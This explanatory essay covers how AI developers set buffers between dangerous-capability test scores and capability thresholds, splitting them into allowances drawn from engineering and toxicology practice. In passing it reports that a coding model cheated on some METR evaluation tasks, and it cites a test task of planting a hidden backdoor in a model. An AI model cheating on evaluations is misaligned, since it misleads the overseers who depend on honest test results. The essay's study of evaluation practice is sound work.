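# Splitting an AI Dangerous-Capability Buffer into Separate Calibrated Allowances

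## What a capability buffer is and what it has to cover

A dangerous-capability evaluation is a test of how far an AI model could help someone cause large-scale harm, or could cause it while acting alone. The tests cover matters such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI research carried out without people. AI companies run them before releasing a new model, and often during its training, to decide how tightly they must guard it. Twelve companies had published policies for doing this by the end of 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). (METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models.)

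Nine of those twelve policies contain capability thresholds, which are levels of a dangerous capability at which a developer requires stronger safeguards. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model at that level needs stricter controls on its use, and its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) need better protection from theft. The policy's July 2026 version still lists capability thresholds that would call for heightened mitigations, now among its recommendations for the whole industry.

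A threshold of this kind describes something that could happen in the world, so someone has to decide which test score corresponds to it. In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) start from the decision the test will inform, such as whether to release a model. They then identify who might do harm and how, which capability would make the critical difference to that person, and at what level it becomes dangerous. Their running example is a software developer at a power plant or similar site who has no training in cyberattacks. The critical capability is moving from one machine to others inside the network while running malicious code, and they suggest setting the threshold at a model whose code does this and causes damage 10% of the time. They want experts to agree on the threshold while designing the test, because arguing about it after the results are in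 is far more harmful. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, also map each threshold to a measurable score, and would schedule the preparation of safeguards using forecasts of when models will reach it.

A developer that waited for a test to show that a model had reached the capability threshold would often act too late. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) gives the practical reasons: models come in discrete sizes, testing takes time and effort, and a model can pass the threshold in the middle of a training run. Anthropic therefore designed its tests to trigger at a somewhat lower capability than the one it was worried about. The alert level is the lower test result at which a developer acts, and the buffer is the distance between that level and the capability threshold. Anthropic aimed for a sixfold buffer in 2023. Google's *Frontier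 Safety Framework* (2026) places "alert thresholds" marginally below its capability thresholds, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to a safety margin.

Developers respond differently when a model reaches the alert level. Google assesses how close the model is to the capability threshold, with outside experts if needed, and draws up a response plan. The plan usually involves applying safeguards, but if the model still looks distant from the threshold and the risk acceptable, Google may move the alert level instead. Anthropic's 2023 rules were stricter and allowed training to continue only if the security measures for the next level were already in place. Otherwise, Anthropic would pause training and check whether the test had been too cautious. If it had, Anthropic would write new tests. If the model was close to the threshold, training would stay paused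 until the measures were in place.

### From the day of the test to six months after release

A model's real capability can exceed its test result, either at the time of the test or later, for four reasons. METR's November 2025 evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, illustrates most of them with numbers. METR estimated the model's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, meaning it has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a skilled human that long.

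That number was uncertain even at the time. The 95% confidence interval ran from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, and METR attributed much of the spread to the choice of tasks. The result also depended on grading. METR marked runs in which the model had cheated as failures, and counting them as successes would have given 3 hours 50 minutes. This uncertainty is benchmark noise, the variation in a test score from the choice of tasks, repeated runs and grading.

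A test may also understate what a model can do because of an elicitation shortfall, the gap between what the test drew out of the model and what techniques known at the time could have drawn out. Much of this depends on the scaffold, the software that gives a model instructions and tools and keeps track of its work. METR measured a time horizon of under an hour with OpenAI's own Codex scaffold, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes for the same model with METR's usual scaffold. The two sets of tasks differed somewhat, so the comparison is rough, but a tester with only the Codex scaffold would have reported less than 40% of the longer time horizon. METR thought a still better scaffold was possible but unlikely to change its conclusions. It also let the model use up to 32 million tokens (fragments of text) on each attempt, though tokens beyond 5 million helped only modestly.

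Post-release enhancement is capability added to a released or stolen model later, through tools, scaffolding, fine-tuning (further training on a narrow set of examples) or more computing power when the model is used. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of gain: those from extra computing, those from better surrounding systems, and those that arise when a government or other actor combines the model with classified data or restricted equipment. It says developers can hardly test for the third kind at all. Its example of a better system is Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, which gave a language model a code browser and a debugger and became the first such agent to discover a previously unknown software vulnerability. Once someone has worked out a scaffold, others can freely copy it, and a developer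 cannot foresee every scaffold. OpenAI's policy, quoted in METR's comparison, therefore treats the result of any one-time elicitation effort as a lower bound on the capability that may emerge in use. METR gave no numerical estimate of post-release enhancement for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

Growth between assessments is the rise in capability from one round of testing to the next, through further training or newer models. METR projected OpenAI's progress forward and took the 97.5th percentile of its simulations as a worst case, which gave a time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, about five times the measured value. That figure includes noise as well as growth, because each simulation began from a different plausible estimate of the current time horizon. METR thought most reasonable projections would stay below 20 hours, which it still considered too low for the dangers it was studying,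 so it judged the risk from six more months of development to be low.

Published policies often don't make clear which of these a buffer is meant to cover. Google's glossary ties the alert level to growth, in that the level should account for a model reaching the capability threshold before the next assessment. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scored an earlier version of the same policy, interpreted the "safety buffer" as mainly covering post-training enhancement and asked Google to make this explicit.

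### The basic inequality

Developers tend to describe capability gains as multiples. Anthropic's unit is effective compute, which is training compute (the amount of calculation used to train a model) adjusted for better methods. A model has four times the effective compute of an earlier one if it does as well on the relevant tasks as the earlier one would have done with four times the training compute, whether the gain came from more chips or better training methods. Anthropic called measuring effective compute an open research question. Gains in time horizon can also be expressed as multiples.

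If each source multiplies capability by some factor, a model is safely below the threshold when

measured capability × shortfall × enhancement × growth × noise < capability threshold.

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, log(*ab*) = log *a* + log *b*, so on a logarithmic scale the same condition reads

*m* + *s* + *e* + *g* + *n* < *T*,

where *m* is the logarithm of the measured capability, *T* that of the threshold, and the letters between stand for the shortfall, enhancement, growth and noise. An allowance is a part of the buffer reserved for one of these. The buffer has to be at least *s* + *e* + *g* + *n*, and the alert level sits that far below *T*.

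On a base-2 logarithmic scale, each unit is a doubling. A fourfold gain is two doublings, and two fourfold gains in a row make a sixteenfold gain, or four doublings. METR's confidence interval extends 87 minutes below the estimate and 188 minutes above it, but it is symmetric in doublings because each end is a factor of 2.16, or 1.1 doublings, from the estimate.

Summing the four quantities assumes that they share a unit and that each factor does not depend on the others, so that a new scaffold multiplies a strong model's capability by as much as a weak one's. Adding the allowances in full also makes the buffer large enough for all four to be used up at once.

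### Which decision needs which allowance

Suppose a developer set a capability threshold at a time horizon of 24 hours and then measured 2.7 hours, as METR did. The threshold is 8.9 times the measurement, or 3.2 doublings above it. The threshold is hypothetical, as are the shortfall and enhancement in the table. The noise figure comes from the upper end of METR's interval, and the two growth rates are the slower and faster trends METR compared its result with.

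| Source | Multiple | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation shortfall (invented) | 1.25 | 0.3 |
| Post-release enhancement (invented) | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Benchmark noise | 2.16 | 1.1 |
| Growth in six months, doubling every seven months | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Growth in six months, doubling every four months | 2.8 | 1.5 |

To release this model as it is, the buffer has to cover the shortfall, the enhancement and the noise. It doesn't have to cover growth, because nobody is going to train the model further. The three allowances total 2.0 doublings, well below the 3.2 available.

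If the developer continues training or waits six months before testing again, the buffer must also cover growth in capability. The total is then 2.9 doublings on the slower trend, which still fits, and 3.5 on the faster one, which does not. A single capability threshold can therefore need more than one alert level. Here the level is about 6 hours for the release and, for the six-month wait, 3.3 hours on the slower trend or 2.1 hours on the faster one. The model measured at 2.7 hours is clear to release in every case, but it is clear to build on only if the slower trend holds.

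Existing policies already keep the two decisions apart, though without this kind of arithmetic. In 2023, Anthropic distinguished the risks of deploying a model from the risks of merely possessing one, which might be stolen or escape during internal use. METR compared policies and found conditions for halting deployment in nine and for halting development in eight. OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before releasing a model that reaches a "High" threshold, and safeguards during development for a model that reaches a "Critical" one.

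Growth is also the only source the developer partly controls, since testing more often leaves less time for it. Anthropic's 2025 policy called for a full assessment after a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. If a model came out just below a threshold, the responsible officer could limit further training to less than a fourfold increase. Enhancement is harder to limit. A company that runs a model on its own servers can retest and withdraw it, so the allowance only has to cover the time until the next test plus the time the company needs to react. That limit doesn't apply to published or stolen weights, which nobody can recall. Anthropic included headroom for changes that a thief or a fine-tuning customer might make in the months after testing, but admitted that estimating their effect "is very difficult given the state of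 research today".

### Bias and uncertainty

Each source of error can have an expected size and a spread around it, and the two need different treatment. If testers know that the true figure is about 28% higher than the test result, they should raise the result by 28%, which is a correction to *m*. The allowance covers the chance that the true error is larger than expected.

The 28% comes from METR's case. METR reviewed failed attempts by an earlier version of the model and found seven problematic tasks, some of which were ambiguously worded or assumed tools the agent did not have. Excluding these tasks raised the estimate from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes, and raised the estimate for GPT-5, the earlier model, by the same proportion. METR kept the lower figure as its headline. The change was small compared with the confidence interval, and METR had inspected only failures, so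 any undeserved successes still counted and the corrected estimate is probably too high. The correction for a known bias may therefore be uncertain too.

Evaluations can also overstate practical ability. METR found that AI agents do better on software benchmarks than in messier real settings, so it treated its time horizons as rough upper bounds on practical ability. Because it had no figure for the difference, the correction stayed informal.

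The same distinction applies to growth. If capability has been doubling every seven months, the forecast for the next six is about 0.9 doublings, and a margin is needed only for the possibility of faster growth. A buffer that has to cover an expected change or an uncorrected bias is partly used up before anything has gone wrong. Something like this seems to have happened at Anthropic. In a comment on the LessWrong post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a member of the company's Alignment Stress-Testing team wrote that there had been significant under-elicitation in its tests, but that the distance to the thresholds was large enough to keep the risk of crossing them low. That may well have been the right call, but it left less of the distance for the other sources than the test results suggested.

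### Three positions

There are roughly three views on how a developer should set the distance. The first is to keep a single buffer large enough to cover all the sources together. The second is to give each source its own calibrated allowance, which means using data to choose a size that the real error or change exceeds no more often than a stated rate. The third is to use no numerical buffer and have experts judge from all the evidence whether the model is far enough from the threshold. No AI company appears to have published a policy that splits the buffer into fully calibrated allowances.

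## The case for one undivided buffer

A developer with a single buffer publishes one number, *B*, and acts as soon as *m* + *B* reaches *T*. It doesn't have to say what *B* is for, so there is much less to negotiate than with four allowances. Each separate allowance is an estimate, and a company with a model nearly ready for release has a financial incentive to lower it slightly. Someone could argue that growth has slowed this year, or that the last round of elicitation was unusually thorough. If the company fixed one number in advance, such arguments don't change when it has to act.

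*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* makes the related argument that once a company writes down the maximum risk it will accept, outsiders can see when it relaxes its standards. Anthropic's first policy is probably the closest any company has come to writing down a buffer in this way.

### A sixfold buffer and a fourfold interval

Anthropic (2023) promised to test for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even during a training run. It also promised to test every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. The company was following this schedule in 2024, according to *Anthropic reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy*. Anthropic set a sixfold buffer, larger than the fourfold testing interval, so that training could safely continue during testing.

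The worst case is a model that scores just under the alert level. Anthropic carries on training, and by the next test effective compute has risen fourfold. The model is then a factor of 6/4 = 1.5 below the capability threshold. On a logarithmic scale growth has taken log 4 / log 6, or about 77%, of the buffer. The other 23% has to cover everything else. The split depends heavily on how often the developer tests:

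| Rise in effective compute between tests | Left of a sixfold buffer | In doublings | Share of the buffer left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 3× | 1.58 | 61% |
| 4× | 1.5× | 0.58 | 23% |
| 6× | 1× | 0 | 0% |

Anthropic suggested the twofold interval itself, as something that more dangerous models might warrant.

The 1.5 also has to cover training during the tests. Suppose a run has taken 60 days before a test is due, and the test takes ten more. If the run continues at the same speed, effective compute rises by another factor of 70/60, and the remaining margin falls from 1.5 to about 1.3. That margin has to cover the elicitation shortfall, later enhancement and benchmark noise. Most models would have more room, since few will have been just below the alert level at the previous test. But a buffer is meant for the unlucky cases, and in those cases Anthropic's buffer was mostly an allowance for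 growth.

### Caution outside the buffer

The 1.5 looks less alarming next to the rest of the policy, because Anthropic had put further margins into the capability threshold and the tests. The threshold was AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), the first level at which Anthropic required substantially stronger safeguards. A model counted as ASL-3 if it already had the dangerous capability, or if post-training costing less than 1% of its total training cost would give it that capability. For a model that cost $100 million to train, that means less than $1 million of post-training. This post-training was assumed to use the best techniques Anthropic knew of at the time, including fine-tuning, scaffolding, tools and better prompts. The clause therefore deals mainly with the elicitation shortfall and doesn't cover techniques invented later.

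The tests for autonomous capabilities had their own margins. Anthropic listed five placeholder tasks, such as fine-tuning an open-source language model to give it a hidden backdoor, and wanted each to take a human expert roughly two to eight hours. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, because Anthropic expected that someone could easily improve a model with a 10% success rate. This rule is cautious because it is lenient about what counts as a pass. A model that succeeds on only 7% of its attempts has about an even chance of passing. Anthropic set the alert level at passing half the tasks, a threshold it called conservative and chose in order to implement the buffer. Testers could spend about $1,000 on each attempt and were to raise that budget to account for known ways of improving the model's performance that they had not yet built.

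The company with the best-known single buffer did not really rely on it alone. It handled much of the elicitation shortfall through the threshold definition and the test rules, and used the numerical buffer for growth. The total margin was therefore larger than the margin for the unlucky case suggests, but by an unknown amount, because the company never published a conversion between those rules and the buffer. The one-in-ten rule could have been equivalent to a factor of 1.2 in effective compute or a factor of 5.

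### Checking the number

On paper, the policy made the sixfold figure hard for a manager to override on judgment alone. After an alert paused training, Anthropic could resume before the security measures were ready only if the test had been too cautious, which it defined as leaving a buffer of more than sixfold. Even then, it first had to amend the policy, which required the board's approval after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body.

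This procedure assumes someone can tell how far below the threshold a test triggers. Anthropic (2026) reviewed its policy's first year in the October 2024 entry of its public log of policy changes, and admitted that its evaluations in one domain were "not explicitly designed to establish the 6x scaling buffer". Its techniques could not predict the buffer confidently, so it had relied on empirical observations and rough predictions. Anthropic thought the risk was minimal while capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but said that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

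In the same review, Anthropic reported finishing its latest round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. The fixed deadline made the delay easy to identify but didn't prevent it.

 Anyone with a calendar could check the interval, to the day. Nobody, including Anthropic, could check the buffer.

The link between the number and the test scores also caused a public dispute. The 2023 policy defined an ASL-3 model in one place as one with a 50% success rate on the listed tasks, but elsewhere gave 50% as the conservative alert level below ASL-3. Read literally, the alert level and the capability threshold were the same score, so the buffer was zero. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* accused Anthropic of treating a threshold as a mere warning line, then withdrew the charge after a commenter offered another reading. On that reading, the threshold was 50% on the whole class of two-to-eight-hour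 tasks, and the five listed tasks were a sample from it. The commenter still thought 50% on the five tasks was a poor alert level, because a model that can pass more than half of the class might easily pass only two of the five. Indeed, a model able to pass 60% of such tasks would pass two or fewer out of five about 32% of the time.

Anthropic replaced the policy in October 2024, just under thirteen months after it took effect. The new version lengthened the testing interval from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing. In a footnote, Anthropic informally estimated that post-training improvements were worth a factor of three a year. At that rate, three months of improvement comes to a factor of 1.3, which is within the old margin of 1.5, but six months comes to 1.7, which exceeds it. This comparison is rough because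 some of the improvement may already have been counted as growth in effective compute.

A commenter on *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* objected that the new version left practically nothing predefined, and that the chief executive, who reviewed the evidence, had a strong incentive to deploy. That fear is the reason for the single number. But the number did not bind Anthropic for long either. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, which discusses a later rewrite, pointed out that the company had always been able to revise its commitments, though readers could easily get the impression that it had given up that ability. A voluntary number can stop a company from quietly making an exception, but the company can still openly change the rule.

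### Google's buffer without a number

Google DeepMind has kept an undivided buffer since 2024, but its framework has never given the buffer's size. In the first version, Google DeepMind (2024) aimed to test its models after every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress, and promised tests with an "adequate safety buffer" to cover the gap between rounds. A sixfold rise between tests can use up a sixfold buffer like Anthropic's, so an adequate buffer would have had to be larger.

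In the February 2025 version, Google DeepMind reserved the option of testing more often, or adjusting the alert level, if the rate of progress suggested that the buffer was no longer adequate. Google kept that option in version 3.1, published in April 2026. Rijo (2026) noted in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* that this was still the newest version in late September. Version 3.1 contains no figure for the buffer and no interval in effective compute. Google now assesses a new frontier model before its first external release, and later versions if they have changed substantially. The alert level may be based on expert assessments and other information as well as test results.

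An adjustable buffer makes some sense under this schedule. Anthropic's fourfold interval adjusted itself, since faster progress brought the next test forward. If a developer tests at each release instead, the growth between tests depends on how quickly it improves its models and how often it releases them, so a buffer that was big enough last year may be too small now. Google also has a reason not to use the same margin everywhere. It says its evaluations must be conservative because outsiders may put far more effort into drawing out dangerous capabilities than its own testers do. It makes an exception for AI research, where it doesn't expect anyone else to try much harder than it does.

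The drawback is that outsiders can't tell whether Google has kept to its buffer, because Google can move the alert level up or down and decides what counts as adequate. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, found the new version better overall but still dependent on internal judgment, with limited external accountability.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* supports the same conclusion for the industry as a whole. It scored twelve companies' policies, including Google's earlier version, on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps such as pausing development.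 A low score means that outsiders have little to hold a company to, but it doesn't show that the company behaves carelessly, because the criteria tested only whether commitments existed on paper.

These arguments support committing in advance more than they support committing to one number, since a company could publish four allowances and bind itself to them just as firmly. The advantages specific to a single number are that there are fewer estimates to dispute and that the sources can share the whole buffer.

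### Sharing the room

A single number doesn't show which source has used up the buffer. If a model turns out to be closer to the threshold than expected, the developer can't tell from the total whether to test more often, improve its elicitation or restrict what customers can attach to the model.

One argument for a single buffer is that it covers whichever source of error turns out to be large, without anyone having to guess beforehand. Anthropic planned to use its buffer this way. If it discovered that testers had under-elicited a model already on sale, it would stop deploying the model to new customers and look for serious risks among existing ones. It expected the buffer to make withdrawing the model altogether seldom necessary. It also relied on the buffer for tests in the middle of training, when a model has not yet had all its fine-tuning and may score below its real ability. Anthropic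 had sized the buffer by comparison with growth, but also meant it to cover under-elicitation.

One shared buffer can be smaller than separate allowances combined. In an invented example, growth between tests can reach 2.0 doublings and a new scaffold can add up to 1.2. A sixfold buffer covers 2.58 doublings, so if growth in one period is only 1.0 and the scaffold adds the full 1.2, the total is 2.2 and the undivided buffer holds. Separate allowances large enough for each source's worst case would need 3.2 doublings, or a buffer of about nine instead of six, and the developer would have to act on models that the shared buffer lets through. The smaller buffer is enough only if the two worst cases don't occur together.

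A shared buffer also makes it easy to count the same margin more than once. One person checks fourfold growth against a sixfold buffer, another checks a twofold elicitation shortfall, and a third checks a twofold gain from new tools. Each fits within the buffer, but together they multiply capability by sixteen. A developer can prevent this by keeping a running list of how much of the buffer each source has used. However, filling in the list requires estimating each source separately, which is most of the work that a single number was supposed to avoid.

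## The case for separate allowances, and the fields that already use them

To turn such a running list into separate allowances, a developer only has to set an allowance for each source in advance and publish the evidence for its size.

Separate allowances can each be assigned to someone responsible for getting them right. The people who forecast training progress can be responsible for the growth allowance and check their forecast against the next model. The people who build scaffolds can be responsible for the elicitation shortfall, which they can estimate by giving a second team a month to beat their score. Estimating the noise allowance requires repeated test runs, and estimating the enhancement allowance requires a record of how much older models gained from tools released after them. These different kinds of data go out of date at different speeds.

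Separate allowances also let a developer adjust the buffer as it learns more. Suppose a company improves its elicitation and cuts the likely shortfall from 0.6 doublings to 0.3. It can then reduce the buffer by 0.3 doublings and cite the experiment that justifies the change. If the buffer were undivided, the company would have to keep the old total or argue for a new one. Similarly, if growth speeds up, the company has to lower the alert level by the increase in the growth allowance.

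### Two AI texts that name the sources

In March 2024, METR published an example protocol for testing whether a model could carry out harmful projects by itself. The tester runs the model on a set of tasks, combines the results into one score, adjusts the score for further scaling, elicitation and other factors, and then compares it with a threshold. Raising the score has the same effect as lowering the threshold by the same amount.

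The adjustment depends on what the developer wants to do next. A developer that wants to train a model with four times the effective compute must show that it would be safe to possess the resulting weights, so it has to add the expected gain from scaling. A developer that wants to publish the weights has to consider how other people might fine-tune them. METR also mentions adjusting for a given number of months of further elicitation effort. To account for noise, it uses a 95% confidence interval. If the interval includes the threshold, the tester either runs all the tasks again, with a correction for stopping early, or treats the model as above the threshold. The protocol therefore covers all four sources, although METR doesn't set them out as separate allowances.

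The score is an early relative of METR's time horizon. METR sorts tasks into seven levels by how long they take a person. Level 0 covers tasks of one to four minutes, level 1 those of four to about fifteen minutes, and so on up to level 6, which covers 64 to 256 hours. The tester averages the success rates within each level and adds the seven averages to get a total, *L*. The horizon score in hours is

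*H* = 4ᴸ / 60.

One of METR's sample models succeeds on 100%, 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% of tasks at the first five levels and on none at the last two. These rates add up to an *L* of 3.34, which gives a horizon of 4^3.34 minutes, or about 102 minutes (1.7 hours). Each extra point of *L* multiplies the horizon by four, so adjustments to *L* can be added together. If the developer expected scaling to add 0.5 points and better elicitation to add 0.3 (both figures are invented), *L* would rise to 4.14 and the adjusted horizon to 5.2 hours.

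METR chose this kind of score partly so that developers could use it to express a safety buffer. But the score can be misleading. In METR's example, a model that succeeds on 70% of tasks lasting several minutes and 20% of month-long tasks gets a horizon of 2.8 hours, though METR would treat such an odd profile as a warning that the number is wrong. METR also had not verified by experiment that the score rises smoothly with effective compute.

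The protocol includes each adjustment but doesn't specify its size. METR had rough estimates of elicitation gaps and suggested similar experiments to measure how the score rises with compute or effort. It had no mapping from scores to safeguards that it felt able to defend. Its only firm number was a bound for horizon scores below one hour, where none of the actions it considered, including a fourfold scale-up, seems likely to pose more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe. This bound is again a single undivided buffer, and METR called it very conservative.

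The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further in one respect, because companies have signed it. Under Measure 4.1, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces in full, a company must define measurable risk tiers based on capabilities, including at least one that its model has not reached. When the company decides whether a risk is acceptable, it must include a safety margin. The margin has to take account of

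- changes in the sources of risk, such as capability improvements after the assessment
- weaknesses in the assessment, such as under-elicitation or the historical accuracy of similar assessments
- weaknesses in the safeguards, such as someone getting around them.

The first two items largely overlap with the four allowances. The third goes beyond them, because the code's margin applies to the whole risk and not only to the model's capability. The mention of historical accuracy is probably the most useful part for calibrating allowances, since it calls for companies to check how wrong earlier assessments were. But Measure 4.1 only requires the margin to be "appropriate for the systemic risk". It sets no sizes, so a company could satisfy the wording with one number or a written argument.

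Regulators could still learn how companies set their safety margins. Measure 7.2 of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires a company to describe its margins in a report to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose AI models. The report must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which the company's reasoning would no longer hold. The company must update the report if, for example, further training, new tools or more computing power when the model runs materially change what the model can do. For its most capable models, it must send an update at least every six months, with a few exceptions.

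Signing the code is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft among the signatories, while xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter. The Commission and the member states' AI Board have confirmed that following the code is an adequate way to show compliance with the AI Act, which is binding. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand information, fine a company up to 3% of its global turnover or ask it to recall a model, according to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. For models already on the market when the rules first applied, enforcement starts in 2027, as SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) explains. The Commission's *General FAQ* says that if a company adheres to the code, the Commission will concentrate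 on monitoring that adherence. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Signatories therefore have a reason to write down some margin, but no reason yet to split it into separate allowances.

In one of its sample policies for companies that want to follow the code, METR proposes quantitative margins wherever a company can calibrate an evaluation method well. The company would express the margin as a proportion, base it on the historical accuracy of its evaluations and widen it for more severe risks. Where it can't calibrate a method well, it would rely on expert judgment. The August 2025 text in METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is vaguer, and mostly repeats the code's list of things a margin should account for.

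### How structural engineers split a safety factor

Structural engineers also used to rely on a single safety factor. They kept the calculated stress from the expected loads below the material's strength divided by that factor. The same factor had to cover both the weight of a concrete floor, which engineers know quite accurately, and the worst storm of the next fifty years, which they can't know.

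In an invented example, wind pulls one side of a tower upward with a force of 100, and the tower's weight presses that side down with 90. An engineer who applies a safety factor of 1.5 to the net pull of 10 makes the tower strong enough for 15. If the wind force is just 10% higher than expected, the net pull doubles to 20 and the tower fails. If the engineer instead applies the factor to only the wind, the tower has to withstand 150 − 90 = 60.

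The Eurocodes, the European standards for structural design, apply a separate safety factor, called a partial factor, to each load or material. Engineers typically multiply permanent loads by 1.35 and variable loads such as snow by 1.5. They divide the strength of concrete by 1.5 and that of reinforcing steel by 1.15.

The theory behind the factors starts from a target for the whole structure. Suppose that the logarithms of the strength and of the load both follow a bell curve, with standard deviations *r* and *q*, and that the two vary independently. The structure stands as long as log strength minus log load is above zero. That difference has a standard deviation of

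*d* = √(*r*² + *q*²).

The reliability index, β, is the number of these standard deviations between the average case and failure. EN 1990, the Eurocode that sets out the basis of design, has a target of β = 3.8 for ordinary buildings over 50 years, which corresponds to a failure probability of about 1 in 14,000. The required distance between average log strength and average log load is β*d*. Because *d* equals *r*²/*d* + *q*²/*d*, the engineer can divide the distance in two:

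β*d* = (*r*/*d*)β*r* + (*q*/*d*)β*q*.

The ratios *r*/*d* and *q*/*d* are the sensitivity factors, usually written α. The more a source contributes to the overall uncertainty, the larger its α and its share of the margin. To avoid recalculating the factors for every building, EN 1990 fixes α at 0.8 for strength and 0.7 for loads. The squares of the exact ratios add to 1, whereas 0.8² + 0.7² = 1.13, so the fixed values are slightly cautious.

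For strength, αβ is 0.8 × 3.8 = 3.04. The design value, the strength an engineer may count on, is therefore 3.04 standard deviations below the middle of the distribution on the logarithmic scale. If *V* is the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) and isn't much above 20%, this comes to

design strength = median × exp(−3.04*V*).

Engineers don't start from the median, though. They start from the characteristic strength, which 95% of the material exceeds, and which equals the median × exp(−1.645*V*). The partial factor is the characteristic strength divided by the design strength:

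γ = exp(3.04*V* − 1.645*V*) = exp(1.395*V*).

With a coefficient of variation of 15%, γ = exp(0.209), or about 1.23.

The Eurocode factor for concrete is 1.5 because the strength of the material isn't the only thing that can be off. A commentary on Eurocode 2, the standard for concrete, that the European Concrete Platform published in 2008 derives the factors for steel and concrete from three sources of error each:

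| Source of error (coefficient of variation) | Reinforcing steel | Concrete |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the material | 4% | 15% |
| Dimensions of the finished part | 5% | 5% |
| Calculation method | 2.5% | 5% |
| Combined (root of the sum of squares) | 6.9% | 16.6% |
| Resulting factor | 1.15 | 1.29 |

The combined figure replaces *V* in the first term of the exponent, and the second term keeps the variation of the material alone. The resulting exponential covers uncertainty. For concrete, the code multiplies it by 1.15 to correct a known bias, because concrete in a building tends to be weaker than the specially made samples that laboratories crush. The product is 1.49, which the code rounds to 1.5.

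An annex to Eurocode 2 also lets engineers reduce the factor for concrete to 1.4 if quality control keeps the dimensions within tighter limits and the variation in strength to 10% or less. The formula gives 1.42 for a 10% variation, which is close to the permitted value.

This algebra also weakens one of the arguments for a shared buffer. In the earlier example, separate worst-case allowances of 2.0 doublings for growth and 1.2 for a new scaffold added up to 3.2, more than the 2.58 in a sixfold buffer. Suppose instead that the developer has already corrected for the expected changes, and that 2.0 and 1.2 are the 95% limits on the remaining errors, which are independent and normally distributed. The joint limit is then √(2.0² + 1.2²) = 2.3 doublings. Splitting it by the sensitivity factors gives allowances of 1.7 for growth and 0.6 for the scaffold, which together fit inside the sixfold buffer.

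With these smaller allowances, a new scaffold would exceed its 0.6 doublings about one time in five, even though the total would hold 95% of the time. Whoever is responsible for that allowance would regularly report an overrun, and the developer would have to check the total before deciding that anything was wrong. Making each allowance hold 95% of the time by itself would bring the total back to 3.2 doublings.

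EN 1990 describes its failure probabilities as notional values for comparing designs, and says that most real failures come from human error, which the factors don't cover. It also says that most of the Eurocode factors were based mainly on long experience of building. Engineers chose factors that would roughly reproduce the level of safety of the many existing buildings that had stayed up. Reliability theory helped them distribute the margin more sensibly, but for the most part they didn't use it to decide how large the total should be.

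### The hundredfold factor in toxicology

Toxicologists split a safety factor with far less data. To set a safe daily intake of a food additive, regulators traditionally took the highest dose that caused no harm in animals and divided it by 100. Lehman and Fitzhugh of the US Food and Drug Administration proposed the factor of 100 in 1954, based largely on judgment. Toxicologists later came to treat it as two factors of ten, one in case people are more sensitive than the test animals and one because some people are more sensitive than others.

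*Data-derived safety factors for the evaluation of food additives and environmental contaminants* (Renwick, 1993) divided each factor of ten again, into kinetics and dynamics. Kinetics is how the body absorbs, breaks down and excretes a chemical, which determines how much of it reaches an organ. Dynamics is how strongly the organ reacts to that amount. Renwick gave kinetics a factor of 4 and dynamics a factor of 2.5. The International Programme on Chemical Safety, which the World Health Organization runs with other UN agencies, kept those values for the step from animals to people but used 3.16 (the square root of ten) for both kinetics and dynamics when accounting for differences between people. Its 2005 guidance on chemical-specific adjustment factors explains how an assessor can replace any of these four defaults with a measured value and keep the rest.

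The US Environmental Protection Agency did this for boron in 2004. It used data on how quickly the kidneys of pregnant rats and pregnant women clear boron to replace both kinetic factors. It had no comparable data on dynamics, so it kept its default of 3.16 for each dynamic factor.

| Part of the factor | WHO default | EPA value for boron |
|---|---|---|
| Animals to people, kinetics | 4 | 3.3 (measured) |
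| Animals to people, dynamics | 2.5 | 3.16 (default) |
| Between people, kinetics | 3.16 | 2.0 (measured) |
| Between people, dynamics | 3.16 | 3.16 (default) |
| Product | 100 | 66 |

The first measured value, 3.3, was a little higher than the 3.16 the EPA would otherwise have used. The second was lower, and the total fell by about a third.

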